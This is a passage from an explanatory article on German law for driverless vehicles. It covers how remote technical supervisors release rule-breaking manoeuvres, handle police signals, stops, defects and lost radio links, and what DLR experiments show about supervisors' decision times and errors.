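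The distinction affects whether the vehicle must make a proposal and whether the supervisor may choose a manoeuvre that the vehicle has not suggested. Annex 1 to the Ordinance, in the consolidated text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, treats the two cases together. Under number 14.1, a vehicle that cannot continue "because of a traffic situation" can propose manoeuvres, and the driving function must validate any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. A control desk built to this description could let the supervisor specify a manoeuvre in either case, but the Act expressly provides for this only under section 1e(3). A cautious supervisor would keep to the vehicle's proposals when the only obstacle is a traffic rule.

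### What the vehicle must send and display

Under number 14.1 of Annex 1, the vehicle must send enough data with a proposal for the supervisor to judge the situation. Neither this provision nor section 1e(2) number 4 prescribes a number of cameras, image resolution, field of view or maximum transmission delay. The manufacturer can choose how to present the scene, subject to the KBA's examination for the operating permit.

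This allows different designs but makes "sufficient" hard to define. A still photograph may be enough to show that a lorry is parked, but it cannot show how fast a car is approaching or what a person's hand movement means. A manufacturer that wants one interface for every kind of request will probably need live video.

The vehicle must also alert the supervisor with a visible, audible or otherwise perceptible signal (section 1e(2) number 9). If a person is to drive the vehicle beyond its operating area, number 14.2 of Annex 1 requires the prompt to that driver to grow steadily stronger, for example through louder tones or stronger vibrations. No such requirement applies to requests to the supervisor, even though a missed request can leave a vehicle standing in the road.

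Several rules protect the connection itself:

- Number 16 of Annex 1 requires encrypted radio links based on open, established standards, and gives the internet security protocol TLS 1.3 as an example.
- Number 6 requires the integrity, authenticity and availability of transmitted data. It recommends a central secure control unit as the gateway between the outside world and the vehicle's internal networks.
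- Number 15 applies most of UN Regulation No. 155, the international rules on vehicle cybersecurity.

Authenticity matters particularly for a release, because a forged one could send a vehicle into the oncoming lane. The final check would still apply, but no human would have assessed the manoeuvre. The German federal government also expected redundancy, so that the vehicle stays connected to the supervisor when one radio link fails.

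According to number 14, the vehicle should need to interact with the supervisor only in exceptional situations. This is both a technical requirement and an assumption about traffic. Whether the assumption holds depends on the streets in the operating area. On a narrow shopping street with many deliveries, the vehicle could need the supervisor every day.

### Whether the supervisor has to approve

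Under section 1f(2) number 1, the supervisor must approve a manoeuvre if the vehicle has indicated it, the data allow a judgement, and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety. The supervisor may not leave passengers waiting because they dislike taking responsibility or want to finish another task first. However, the last two conditions call for judgement, so in practice the supervisor has considerable room to decline.

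The government's bill contained only the first two conditions, so a supervisor with enough data would apparently have had to release the manoeuvre even if the data showed it was dangerous. The Bundesrat noticed this problem, and its comments and the government's replies are in a second parliamentary paper with the same title as the bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

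The Bundesrat argued that the word "manoeuvre" (Fahrmanöver) in the bill could give the impression that the supervisor always had to approve some kind of movement, even though leaving the vehicle where it was might be the only safe way to avoid a collision. The word normally implies movement and would cover staying put only on a very broad reading. The Bundesrat also argued that staying put needs its own decision, because a stationary vehicle can be a hazard to others.

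The government agreed that the provision needed clarification. The Act as passed does not redefine "manoeuvre", but it adds the duty to assess and the condition about traffic safety. The vehicle does not need approval to remain stationary. A supervisor who declines to approve a manoeuvre must still deal with the stopped vehicle under numbers 3 and 4 of section 1f(2).

The consequence of a failed condition depends on which condition fails. If the vehicle has not indicated a manoeuvre, the supervisor has nothing to approve. A supervisor who notices on a screen that a waiting vehicle could drive round an obstacle has no duty under number 1 to suggest it.

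The supervisor has no duty to release a manoeuvre if the data do not allow a judgement. The conditions limit this duty but do not forbid a release. However, the Act requires an assessment, and a supervisor who approves a manoeuvre without being able to see the road has not made one. It is sensible to decline until the vehicle sends better data or a different proposal.

If the manoeuvre would endanger traffic safety, the supervisor must leave the vehicle where it is. This condition is hard to apply because driving into an oncoming lane always carries some risk. For operating areas, section 9(2) of the Ordinance uses the general risk of local traffic as the benchmark for danger to life and limb. Section 1f(2) number 1 has no such benchmark, and it mentions only the danger of the manoeuvre, not the danger of staying put. A reasonable supervisor would compare the two risks, since a vehicle that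 has stopped just beyond a bend may be safer moving slowly round an obstacle than staying where it could be hit from behind.

The supervisor has no set number of seconds in which to decide. The duty begins as soon as the conditions are met, but the vehicle is normally stationary by then, so looking carefully adds more delay than risk. Experiments are needed to show how long people actually take.

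The German federal government described the supervisor's general task as an "Evidenzkontrolle", roughly a check for obvious problems, when explaining why the supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly. The term should not be read as allowing the supervisor to approve a proposed manoeuvre after a quick glance, because the enacted text expressly requires an assessment.

### The vehicle's final check

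After the supervisor releases a manoeuvre, the vehicle must still check it for danger to people before moving. Read literally, section 1e(2) number 5 requires this check only for manoeuvres that the supervisor has specified, but number 14.1 of Annex 1 prohibits a dangerous manoeuvre whether the supervisor specified it or the vehicle proposed it. The driving function remains responsible for carrying out a manoeuvre safely or not at all, based on the current traffic around the vehicle.

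It makes sense to put this check last because the supervisor sees the scene through a camera and a radio link, and several seconds may pass between the decision and the movement. The vehicle's sensors can detect a child who steps into the road during that time.

The two checks also use different tests. The supervisor considers traffic safety, which arguably includes the risk of damage to other vehicles. The final check under number 5 concerns danger to people, including bystanders. Neither number 5 nor number 14.1 requires the vehicle to reassess whether breaking the rule is justified, so the final check will not stop a harmless but unnecessary breach that the supervisor has approved.

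The final check can also block a safe manoeuvre, for example if the vehicle mistakes a plastic bag for a person. The supervisor cannot override the refusal, a restriction that prevents a mistaken or malicious command from causing an accident. They can wait for a new proposal or, where section 1e(3) applies, specify a different manoeuvre. Otherwise somebody may have to go to the vehicle and move it.

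### A delivery van beside a solid line

Suppose a driverless shuttle without a steering wheel is travelling along a two-lane street with a solid centre line. A delivery van has stopped in the shuttle's lane while its driver carries parcels into a building. The shuttle has no room to pass on the right and no side street to turn into before the van. It could pass only by crossing the line, which Germany's highway code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), prohibits.

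The shuttle stops behind the van and switches on its hazard lights. It then proposes to pull out until its left wheels are across the line, pass the van at low speed and return to its lane. It might send the proposal with live images from all sides, a map of the planned path, and the position and speed of every road user it has detected. The law doesn't specifically require any of these items, but the supervisor could hardly judge this manoeuvre without a view of the oncoming lane.

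Section 14(3) of the Ordinance requires the supervisor to find out why the shuttle stopped before ending the minimal-risk state. The supervisor checks whether the van is parked or is the last vehicle in a queue. If it is parked, they look for oncoming traffic and check how far the camera view extends past the van. They should also look for cyclists approaching from behind and for the van driver stepping back into the road, and check that there is enough space to return to the lane.

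| What the supervisor finds | Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The van is parked and the oncoming lane is visibly clear for long enough | Release | The shuttle checks the traffic again and passes |
| The van hides the oncoming lane, or the picture has frozen | No release for now | The shuttle waits until it can send better data or another proposal |
| Oncoming drivers would see the shuttle too late because of a bend | No release | The shuttle stays put; the supervisor informs the passengers and secures the situation |
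| The road is clear, but a cyclist starts to overtake after the release | Release already given | The shuttle does not carry out the manoeuvre |
| The van drives off before the supervisor has decided | No rule-breaking manoeuvre needed | The supervisor lets the shuttle leave the minimal-risk state, and it continues in its lane |

In the last case, the supervisor may still have to make a decision after a van has blocked the road for two minutes and left, even though the shuttle could now continue lawfully. This is because, under number 2 of Annex 1, a vehicle without conventional driving controls can leave the minimal-risk state only when the supervisor prompts it to.

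Section 1e(2) number 5 suggests that the shuttle is not allowed to go ahead on its existing release once the cyclist has passed, at least if the supervisor specified the manoeuvre, because the vehicle goes back into the minimal-risk state. Number 14.1 of Annex 1 refers only to carrying out the manoeuvre or not carrying it out. A manufacturer could argue that the supervisor released a manoeuvre to be driven once the road is clear, so the shuttle may wait for a gap. This would be more convenient on a busy street, but the longer the shuttle waits, the less the supervisor's assessment applies to the traffic it will meet. A release that expires after a short time would be a sensible compromise, although the Ordinance doesn't require one.

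While passing the van, the shuttle must still meet the ordinary driving requirements. Number 1.3(d) of Annex 1 requires a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds with anyone who has priority, unless the manufacturer can justify a different value. Its examples are pedestrian crossings and junctions, but the wording also fits an oncoming car on a street with an obstacle. A release therefore suspends only the rule about the solid line.

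### A police officer's hand signals

After a crash, a police officer may wave traffic across a solid line or through a red light. Under section 36 of the StVO, police signals take precedence over other traffic rules. A vehicle that follows the officer does not break the law, so section 1e(2) number 3 does not apply and no release is needed. The vehicle is supposed to recognise the signal and follow it by itself.

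In March 2021, the Bundesrat proposed adding a letter d to section 1e(2) number 2 that would have expressly required vehicles to obey police signals, as well as blue flashing lights used together with a siren. The Bundesrat argued that a driverless vehicle must clear the road immediately when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must recognise a police officer's directions and act on them as the situation requires. It wanted these rules in the Act itself because they are important in real traffic.

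The German federal government rejected the proposal as unnecessary. It replied that sections 36 and 38 of the StVO, which cover police signals and emergency vehicles, are traffic rules on driving a vehicle, and number 2 already requires the vehicle to comply with all such rules. The reply is legally sound, but it does not explain how a computer should interpret a gesture.

A year later, the Ordinance included some of what the Bundesrat had wanted. Number 1.3(c) of Annex 1 requires the vehicle to recognise police signals and directions and take them into account in its speed and course. Number 1.2(d) requires it to recognise emergency vehicles and respond with suitable manoeuvres. Since these are conditions for the operating permit, a manufacturer cannot leave police signals to the supervisor alone.

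Still, a vehicle may fail to understand a particular officer's directions. The Bundesregierung proposed that the operating area should generally leave out places where the rules are too complex for a vehicle or depend on communication with other road users. This could work for level crossings without barriers, one of its examples, but it works badly for police officers, who may direct traffic on any street after an accident. Section 9(2) of the Ordinance also requires the authority to ignore unforeseeable circumstances when it judges whether an area is suitable.

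If the vehicle detects a person gesturing in the road but cannot interpret the gesture, it should stop. This seems to be an "other impairment" under section 1e(3), so the supervisor could specify a manoeuvre. The supervisor would have to establish that the person is a police officer, that the signal is meant for this vehicle, and where the officer wants it to go. A construction worker's wave does not generally override a red light or a solid line, so if a worker is directing the traffic, the vehicle may need a release for a rule-breaking manoeuvre.

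The supervisor may be able to ask the officer. The German government expected supervisors to contact other road users or the emergency services where necessary, once a vehicle is in the minimal-risk state. An exterior loudspeaker and microphone would make this much easier.

The final check applies even when a police officer gives the order. An officer may want the vehicle to pass close to firefighters so that an ambulance can get through, while the vehicle calculates that this would endanger the firefighters. The StVO obliges road users to follow the officer, but section 1e(2) number 5 forbids the vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people. The Act has no exception for police orders, so somebody might have to move the vehicle by hand.

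### Who decides that breaking a rule is justified

The supervisor decides whether a driverless vehicle may break a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle. The manufacturer's software determines which manoeuvres reach the supervisor and what data come with them. This gives the manufacturer considerable influence over a decision that the law assigns to a person, since a supervisor who sees only one proposal can do little more than accept or decline it.

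None of the three conditions in section 1f(2) number 1 requires the breach to be justified. Read literally, they would oblige the supervisor to approve any safe manoeuvre the vehicle proposes. Suppose the shuttle could either cross the solid line for ten metres or drive the wrong way along an empty one-way street. Both may be safe, but the first is plainly the smaller breach. It would be strange if the supervisor had to approve the second just because the vehicle proposed it.

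The German federal government took a broader view of the supervisor's task. It wrote that the supervisor approves proposed manoeuvres that would normally break a traffic rule but are permissible in the specific situation, such as driving round a crashed vehicle on the wrong side of the road. On this view, the supervisor assesses the reason for breaking the rule as well as the danger. This reading is more convincing, because otherwise the Act would not need human judgement about traffic law and could rely entirely on a calculation of risk.

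It also follows that a supervisor should not give permission in advance. A supervisor who gave shuttles general permission to cross the line outside a particular supermarket would be approving manoeuvres before the vehicle had indicated them and without data on the traffic at the time, even though this would save many requests.

It is not entirely clear whether the supervisor's release makes a manoeuvre lawful. Section 1e(2) number 3 describes continuing the journey as a violation of traffic law, and neither section 1e nor section 1f provides that a release removes the violation. The federal government described such manoeuvres as only "supposedly" breaking the rules, which suggests that it considered them lawful if properly released. It would make little sense to oblige a supervisor to approve a manoeuvre and then treat the approval as an offence, but an express provision would have been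 better. The answer affects liability if the supervisor approves a manoeuvre by mistake.

In the law journal RAW in September 2021, Steven Kleemann and Clemens Arzt questioned whether the procedure was realistic. They described a vehicle that enters the minimal-risk state at every obstacle beside a solid line, proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, and then has to check the manoeuvre again. They also criticised the expectation that supervisors be ready to act at any time. Lawyers had already struggled to define the similar readiness that section 1b requires of drivers of automated cars.

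The federal government partly answered this in its stated reasons. It acknowledged that human drivers solve such situations by cooperating, and that strict obedience to the rules could conflict with everyday traffic. It expected that the technology would not handle every case at first, so a person would have to help. It also believed that vehicles that consistently follow the rules would cause fewer accidents.

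This explains why a person is involved, but it does not address the point about frequency. Waiting for a supervisor a few times a month causes little trouble, but a vehicle that stops at every parked van will delay its passengers and the traffic behind it, and keep supervisors busy with routine approvals. The second check is less of a problem because the vehicle has to monitor its surroundings continuously anyway. On constant readiness, a supervisor whose vehicle has already stopped safely has more time than a driver who must take over a moving car, although other road users may still be at risk while the stopped vehicle blocks the lane.

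The vehicle might not always have to stop before requesting approval. Section 1e(2) number 9 requires it to indicate early enough that it needs a release, which would make little sense if every request came from a stationary vehicle. A shuttle that detects a parked van 150 metres ahead could send its proposal while still driving, and pass without stopping if the supervisor approves in time. However, numbers 3 and 4 provide for a proposal when the vehicle has to enter the minimal-risk state, and number 14.1 of Annex 1 describes a vehicle that has already entered it. A manufacturer would need the KBA to accept the reading that allows requests from a moving vehicle.

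Changing the traffic rules would be a simpler way to avoid routine requests. If the StVO allowed every vehicle to cross a solid line slowly to pass a stationary obstacle when the oncoming lane is clear, the shuttle could legally pass the delivery van without the supervisor's approval. The supervisor would be needed only when the vehicle could not judge the situation.

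## Stopping, restarting and manually moving the vehicle

A vehicle stopped by a broken sensor or a lost radio connection may have no manoeuvre to propose, in which case the supervisor can't restart it by releasing one. Section 1f(2) numbers 2 to 4 of the Road Traffic Act still require the supervisor to react to the vehicle's signals, contact the passengers and secure the traffic. Section 14(3) of the Ordinance regulates when the vehicle may drive itself again and how people may move it until then.

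### Status signals and deactivation

Number 5 of Annex 1 to the Ordinance, in the consolidated text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires the vehicle to check its driving equipment continuously. If anything it needs for safe driving is impaired, the vehicle must enter the minimal-risk state. If a vehicle defect is the cause, number 3 requires the vehicle to use an emergency driving function. The vehicle may brake from its normal speed, but must then continue to its stopping place at walking pace with its hazard lights on.

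Smaller problems need not stop the vehicle. When bad weather or ageing reduces a sensor's performance, numbers 8 and 9 require the vehicle to offset the risk, which it might do by slowing down. The supervisor may therefore receive a status signal from a moving vehicle and have to decide whether to act. The manufacturer's operating manual is meant to help with this, as Annex 3 requires it to set out what to do when a fault disrupts operation.

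If the vehicle indicates that deactivation is necessary, the supervisor must switch off the driving function *unverzüglich*, which in German law generally means without culpable delay. The supervisor may read the message before acting, but may not finish an unrelated phone call first.

Section 1e(2) number 7 already requires the vehicle to stop itself after a serious fault, so it is unclear when it would need this help. The duty is probably a backup for cases where the vehicle detects a problem but does not stop. The vehicle must also give the signal with enough time in reserve, which suggests that the drafters had gradually developing problems in mind.

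The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle without a signal, for example when a passenger collapses or the police report a fire ahead. The government's 2021 bill gave this power to the supervisor alone, but the Act as passed extends it to passengers.

Deactivation makes the vehicle look for the safest possible place to stop. The German federal government expected that, depending on the traffic and how serious the fault is, the vehicle would stop at the next available place rather than brake hard.

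### Passengers and surrounding traffic

The supervisor must contact the passengers without delay whenever the vehicle enters the minimal-risk state. Read literally, this includes a 20-second stop behind a parked van. The Act requires the supervisor to establish contact, which suggests that passengers must be able to reply and that a recorded announcement would not be enough, though it would save work.

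The Act doesn't prescribe what the supervisor should tell passengers after the vehicle stops. On a quiet street they can probably get out, while on a fast road they may be safer in their seats until help arrives. The bill's definition of the minimal-risk state mentioned only the safety of other road users and third parties. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, the committee recommendation on the bill, added the people inside the vehicle.

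The vehicle's hazard lights come on automatically, but section 15 of the highway code (StVO) also requires a warning sign, such as a triangle, if other drivers might not recognise a broken-down vehicle in time, and staff in a control room cannot put one on the road. Bitkom says this rule, like the duties to secure the scene and give first aid after an accident, was written for human drivers and leaves operators of driverless vehicles uncertain.

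In 2021 the German government listed securing broken-down vehicles among the traffic rules for which the keeper must make arrangements under section 1f(1) number 2, so the keeper needs somebody who can get to the vehicle. Sending somebody works less well for first aid, which may have to begin within minutes. The supervisor can do little more than call an ambulance and talk to people at the scene.

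Emergency crews also have to be sure that the vehicle will not start moving while they work on it. The possible safety measures in number 7.2.2 of Annex 1 include a way for crews to shut down the autonomous functions after an accident, leaving only manual operation possible. Crews must have up-to-date information on how to do this. Bitkom still sees a gap, because no specific rules cover how crews at the scene deal with the vehicle or its supervisor. It recommends California's protocol for emergency responders as a model. The criticism is fair because a firefighter who has never seen this type of shuttle needs to reach the right control room immediately.

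### Investigation before a restart

Under Section 14(3), the supervisor must investigate what triggered the minimal-risk state and whether it was necessary before ending it. The supervisor must also document the result. This stops them from dismissing a warning just to keep to the timetable.

The Ordinance doesn't specify how thorough the investigation must be. If the vehicle stopped behind a parked van, looking at the camera images and writing a short log entry should be enough. If the stop is unexplained, the technical supervisor needs to check the error messages and perhaps call the manufacturer.

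Asking whether the stop was necessary helps identify false alarms. If a shuttle stops every afternoon at the same reflective shop window, the records will show a pattern that the manufacturer can correct. However, section 14(3) doesn't require the supervisor to pass the findings on. Section 13(4) requires reports on maintenance and "further examinations" to be deleted after six months. If that includes the supervisor's findings, a problem that occurs only in winter could disappear from the records before the next winter.

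Technical barriers also hinder a hasty restart. A vehicle without conventional driving controls stays in the minimal-risk state until the supervisor prompts it to leave. If the vehicle has a steering wheel and pedals, number 5.2 of Annex 1 requires the driving function to stay blocked while an impairment lasts. This requirement doesn't expressly cover stops with other causes, such as a lost connection, so in those cases the safeguard is the supervisor's duty to investigate.

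### Manual takeover after a defect

If a defect triggered the stop, section 14(3) requires the supervisor to take over the driving task manually until somebody has permanently repaired it. Number 4 of Annex 1 allows two ways of doing this:

| | At walking pace | Faster than walking pace |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the person | Inside the vehicle, or outside and no more than 6 metres away | In a driver's seat |
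| Controls | Controls in the vehicle or a short-range remote control | Controls in the vehicle |
| Specific requirement | The manufacturer must enforce the 6-metre limit by technical means | The seat must meet the applicable vehicle rules |

The person, whom the annex calls a driver, therefore has to be at the vehicle. Nobody may steer it from a control room, even for the few metres needed to clear a junction.

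The Ordinance gives no figure for walking pace. At 5 km/h, moving a shuttle 200 metres into a side street takes about two and a half minutes, but moving it to a depot 3 kilometres away takes 36. The remote control is therefore suitable for clearing the road, but a longer journey needs a driver's seat or a recovery truck. The vehicle could not drive itself to a workshop outside the operating area even without a defect.

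Section 14(3) mentions only the supervisor, but an assistant with the right licence may drive instead, so the supervisor can stay in the control room. Under section 13(3), the keeper must provide instructions for manual driving and make sure staff follow them.

Section 14(3) makes more sense as a ban on autonomous driving until the repair is complete than it does literally, because the literal wording would require somebody to drive a vehicle even if its brakes had failed. On this reading, anyone who moves the vehicle under its own power must drive it manually, but the keeper can also load it onto a truck.

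The ban applies to any defect that triggered the stop. A shuttle that stopped because of a faulty door sensor may not drive itself back to the depot, even when empty. This will sometimes be stricter than safety requires, but it means the supervisor doesn't have to judge remotely which faults are harmless. The Ordinance doesn't define "defect". Mud on a camera lens hardly counts as one, so after an assistant has wiped it off, the supervisor can complete the investigation and restart the vehicle.

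### Removing a vehicle that endangers traffic

If a stopped vehicle endangers the safety and smooth flow of traffic, section 14(3) reverses the order, so the vehicle must be removed from the road without delay and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data. The provision doesn't specify who must remove the vehicle. The supervisor presumably organises the removal as part of securing the traffic, and the keeper provides the staff and equipment.

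In these cases the manual takeover rule doesn't apply either. This might allow a shuttle with a jammed door to drive itself out of a junction if its sensors, steering and brakes still work. But section 14(3) also refers to transporting the vehicle away (Abtransport), which sounds more like removal by a recovery truck. If a front sensor has failed, a cautious supervisor would wait for an assistant either way.

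Section 14(3) of the Ordinance requires the supervisor to base the later investigation on stored driving data, but section 15(2) allows only the KBA and the competent authority to use that data, and only to check compliance with the approval. The supervisor must surely be allowed to use it, since the duty would otherwise be impossible to fulfil, but section 15(2) should expressly permit this.

The data may also be insufficient. Annex 2 covers items such as position, speed, error codes, connection quality and commands sent from outside, but not camera images. The supervisor might learn exactly when a sensor failed without being able to see what was in front of the vehicle. Bitkom proposes requiring short recordings of accidents and similar events, because no driver could describe what happened.

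Bitkom also objects to the duty of immediate removal. It argues that a broken-down vehicle can be safe without leaving the road space, and that removing it at once may cause avoidable logistical work. It would apply the rules for conventional vehicles, which only require the vehicle to be parked properly and safely, including on the street.

This objection is only partly convincing, because the duty applies only when the vehicle endangers traffic. A shuttle parked safely in a bay can stay there. Bitkom's objection to where the vehicle must go is stronger. If an assistant steers a shuttle out of a junction into a bay 30 metres away, the danger is over, but the shuttle is arguably still in the road space (Straßenraum). Calling a truck immediately would achieve nothing. It would be better to require the keeper to have the vehicle moved to a place where it no longer endangers traffic.

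There is still good reason to require a fast response, because a driverless vehicle that breaks down may have nobody trained nearby for the first quarter of an hour, whereas the driver of an ordinary car can put out a triangle, direct traffic or get help to push the car aside. The Ordinance sets no response time, but the authority could impose one under section 9(5) when it approves the operating area.

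### Loss of the radio link

The German federal government explained that, under section 1e(2) number 10 of the Road Traffic Act, the vehicle enters the minimal-risk state when no radio link is good enough for safe autonomous driving. A mobile network outage is not a defect in the vehicle, so the walking-pace limit doesn't apply while the vehicle drives to a stopping place.

During a complete loss of connection, the supervisor cannot speak to the passengers or deactivate the vehicle, but passengers can still switch off the driving function. Once the connection returns, the supervisor must investigate the stop before ending it. If the connection does not return, somebody has to go to the vehicle.

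Section 8(1) number 2 of the Ordinance appears stricter, because it requires that deactivation and the release of manoeuvres be possible in the operating area "at any time" (zu jeder Zeit). Under section 1e(6) of the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, objections and court actions do not suspend a revocation of the approval under section 10(1) number 3 made because this is no longer assured. The service would therefore have to stop while the keeper challenged the decision.

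Bitkom considers "at any time" too vague. Short interruptions are common, for example when a vehicle switches networks, and even robust systems cannot rule them out. The association says they do not affect safe operation, but fears that an authority could treat them as grounds for revocation. It wants the law to specify that continuous performance with suitable backup and fallback systems is enough.

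The Act offers some support for this view. It requires radio links to be "sufficiently" stable, so a link with very short gaps may qualify. Stopping during every gap would also create risks, since the vehicle might block a lane, and would give the supervisor more work.

If a vehicle loses its connection at 50 km/h, it travels about 28 metres in two seconds and almost 140 metres in ten. During that time, it cannot report a fault to the supervisor or receive a command to stop. The German federal government pointed out that in an ordinary vehicle, the driver makes sure it can be stopped if necessary. Remote deactivation partly replaces that safeguard. Deliberate jamming may also cause a lost signal, and the vehicle might not be able to distinguish it from a gap in coverage.

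Bitkom's wording sets no maximum length for an interruption, so an operator with a long dead spot on its route could claim to comply. A limit in seconds, adjusted to the vehicle's speed, would be clearer. The vehicle could keep driving during a brief network change but would have to begin stopping once the interruption exceeded the limit.

### A sensor failure at a junction

Suppose a shuttle without a steering wheel is carrying four passengers and turning at a junction when its front sensor fails. It stops just after the turn and blocks a lane. The times below are illustrative.

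| Time | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | The shuttle detects the failure, reports it and switches to its emergency driving function | Manufacturer, for the vehicle's design |
| 14:03:10 | The shuttle stops with its hazard lights on | Manufacturer, for the vehicle's design |
| 14:03:20 | The supervisor evaluates the fault message and the camera images | Supervisor |
| 14:03:40 | The supervisor speaks to the passengers and asks them to stay seated | Supervisor |
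| 14:04 | The supervisor decides that the shuttle endangers traffic, informs the police and sends an assistant | Supervisor, using staff provided by the keeper |
| 14:18 | The assistant puts out a warning triangle and helps the passengers leave | Keeper, for the arrangements; assistant, for carrying them out |
| 14:22 | The assistant walks beside the shuttle and steers it into a side street by remote control | Assistant, who needs the right licence |
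| 15:10 | A truck takes the shuttle to the depot | Keeper |
| 16:00 | The supervisor investigates the stop from the stored data and documents the result | Supervisor |
| Next day | A mechanic replaces the sensor | Keeper |

The shuttle blocks the lane for almost 20 minutes, mostly because the assistant has to travel to it. The supervisor can shorten this time only by recognising the danger quickly and sending the nearest suitable person.

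If the shuttle had reached a parking bay, the supervisor would have investigated first. The passengers could have got out straight away, and the assistant could have come later. The shuttle still could not have driven itself to the depot, because the failed sensor is a defect.

The Ordinance doesn't specify who decides that the repair is permanent. The person in charge of maintenance is best placed to judge this, so the supervisor should ask them for confirmation before prompting the shuttle to leave the minimal-risk state. If the repair modifies the vehicle, for example with a different type of sensor, section 4(5) requires the KBA's approval before the shuttle can use it.

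## What experiments show about supervising from a control room

The times in the sensor failure example are only illustrative, but researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have measured how long people take to handle simpler requests. They built a workplace for the technical supervisor and tested it with people who hold the qualifications German law requires.

Few experiments resemble the German role this closely. In *Psychologisch-technische Anforderungen an einen Teleoperatorarbeitsplatz*, Gary, Maag and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research for the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). They found too little evidence to derive minimum requirements for a remote operator's workplace from experiments alone, so they also based their requirements, such as a 180-degree front view and a transmission delay under 300 milliseconds, on current practice and law.

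### Situation awareness

A supervisor who receives a request has to work out what is happening around a vehicle they were probably not watching. Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness and usually divide it into three levels: perceiving the relevant objects, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. If a shuttle is stuck behind a delivery van, for example, the supervisor has to see the van and an oncoming car, understand that the van is parked, and predict whether the car will arrive before the shuttle can pass the van and return to its lane.

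A driver builds up this understanding continuously, but a supervisor has to start from scratch using camera images. *Autonom und unfallfrei* (Dix, Helmert et al. 2021), an early analysis by psychologists at TU Dresden and the inspection company DEKRA, collects older findings on the errors to expect. In one experiment, people's estimates of a distance differed by up to 29% depending on whether they sat in a car or on a chair beside it. In another, drivers' estimates of the speed of oncoming vehicles ranged from 50% too low to 13% too high. A supervisor who lets a shuttle into the oncoming lane has to judge both distance and speed, though neither experiment involved a control room.

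### How long people take to decide

In 2021, Dix and colleagues had to rely on times from related tasks. Drivers taking over from an automated car needed 5 to 8 seconds to perceive the scene and more than 20 seconds to understand what other road users were doing. Operators of driverless off-road vehicles needed 29 to 162 seconds, depending on the problem.

*Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) provided the first figures for a workplace designed around the German rules. The researchers analysed data from 34 participants aged 23 to 31, whom they had recruited through universities and research centres. All had a car licence and a degree or technician's certificate in one of the five fields that the Ordinance lists.

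Each participant sat in front of seven screens. The top three showed live video from a simulated shuttle, and the others showed its technical status, incoming requests, a map and a touchscreen for sending commands. The shuttle asked for help in three situations:

| Situation | What the participant did | Mean time to accept the request | Mean time to complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle is unsure whether reflections in a puddle are an obstacle | Cleared it to continue | 7.1 seconds | 33.4 seconds |
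| A parked vehicle blocks the lane | Set waypoints through the oncoming lane | 7.6 seconds | 50.8 seconds |
| A road is closed | Chose another route | 6.4 seconds | 46.3 seconds |

A simple clearance took about 40 seconds from the first signal, and guiding the shuttle round a parked vehicle took almost a minute. These times include operating the touchscreen as well as understanding the scene.

The participants had practised all three requests beforehand, so a supervisor facing an unfamiliar scene would presumably need longer. The participants were also free to respond immediately, whereas a supervisor in a real control room may be talking to a passenger or dealing with another vehicle when the request arrives.

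The vehicle has normally stopped by then, so the delay mainly affects the traffic behind it. A shuttle that meets five parked vans on its route could hold up other drivers for nearly five minutes in total, even if a supervisor is always available.

### Unsafe approvals and unnecessary refusals

The seven-screen experiment measured speed rather than errors of judgement. Clearing the shuttle to drive through the puddle was always the right decision, so it's unclear whether participants would have refused if the water had hidden a deep hole.

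A later DLR experiment comes closer to measuring unsafe approvals. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people to help a simulated shuttle turn left at a busy junction after it had lost the signal from the traffic lights. Participants watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians on a large screen and pressed a button when they thought the gap was long enough, and the shuttle could hit somebody if they chose badly.

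The participants were 20 to 55 years old and did not need a technical qualification. All had held a driving licence for at least two years and had driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the past year. Each made 24 decisions, half of them in fog that reduced visibility to 25 metres. In half the trials, the screen also showed boxes around the relevant road users, a way of displaying what the vehicle's other sensors detect.

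Collisions were significantly more frequent in fog and less frequent with the boxes. With the boxes, participants performed about as well in fog as in clear weather. An earlier DLR experiment using the same left turn produced a similar result, which makes the finding more convincing.

Participants could see much less in fog and made more mistakes, but fog had no significant effect on how long they took to decide. This is worrying because the Road Traffic Act requires the supervisor to release a manoeuvre only if the data allow an assessment. That rule relies on supervisors noticing when they can't see enough. However, the participants were asked to find a gap, whereas a real supervisor could decline and leave the shuttle where it was.

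Participants decided slightly more slowly with the boxes, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They may have become more careful and let short gaps pass. The researchers did not count how many safe gaps participants missed, so the experiment gives no rate of unnecessary refusals. The camera position mattered less. Participants decided faster with a view from directly above than with one from above and behind the shuttle, but neither view significantly changed the number of collisions.

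German law requires the vehicle to make its own check before carrying out a manoeuvre, so a supervisor's mistake that caused a collision in the simulator would not necessarily cause one on the road. The vehicle's check would have to catch the mistake, but it is not fully independent of the supervisor's. If the vehicle's sensors miss a cyclist, the cyclist will have no box on the supervisor's screen, and the vehicle's final check may miss them too.

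The boxes could also encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without properly checking its output. A supervisor who has learned to look for boxes may overlook a cyclist without one. After approving 200 sensible proposals, a supervisor may also approve the next one out of habit.

Neither DLR experiment had the vehicle propose a manoeuvre that the participant should have refused. Researchers could hide a few dangerous proposals among many safe ones and count how many of the dangerous ones participants approve. That would give a better estimate of how much protection the supervisor's decision adds.

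### Idle time, attention and trust

Dix and colleagues cited research suggesting that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have too little to do. Someone who has been idle may therefore struggle with a task they could easily manage if they were already busy. Dix and colleagues expected supervisors to face long quiet periods, sudden peaks when several vehicles need help, and night shifts, which can cause tiredness and more errors.

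The DLR experiments provide little evidence about these problems. The seven-screen experiment lasted about two and a half hours, including training and questionnaires, and the left-turn experiment lasted up to two hours. Participants knew that they would soon have to respond and never had to wait through a quiet shift. The average of six to eight seconds for accepting a request therefore applies to alert people, and a supervisor could take much longer at four in the morning.

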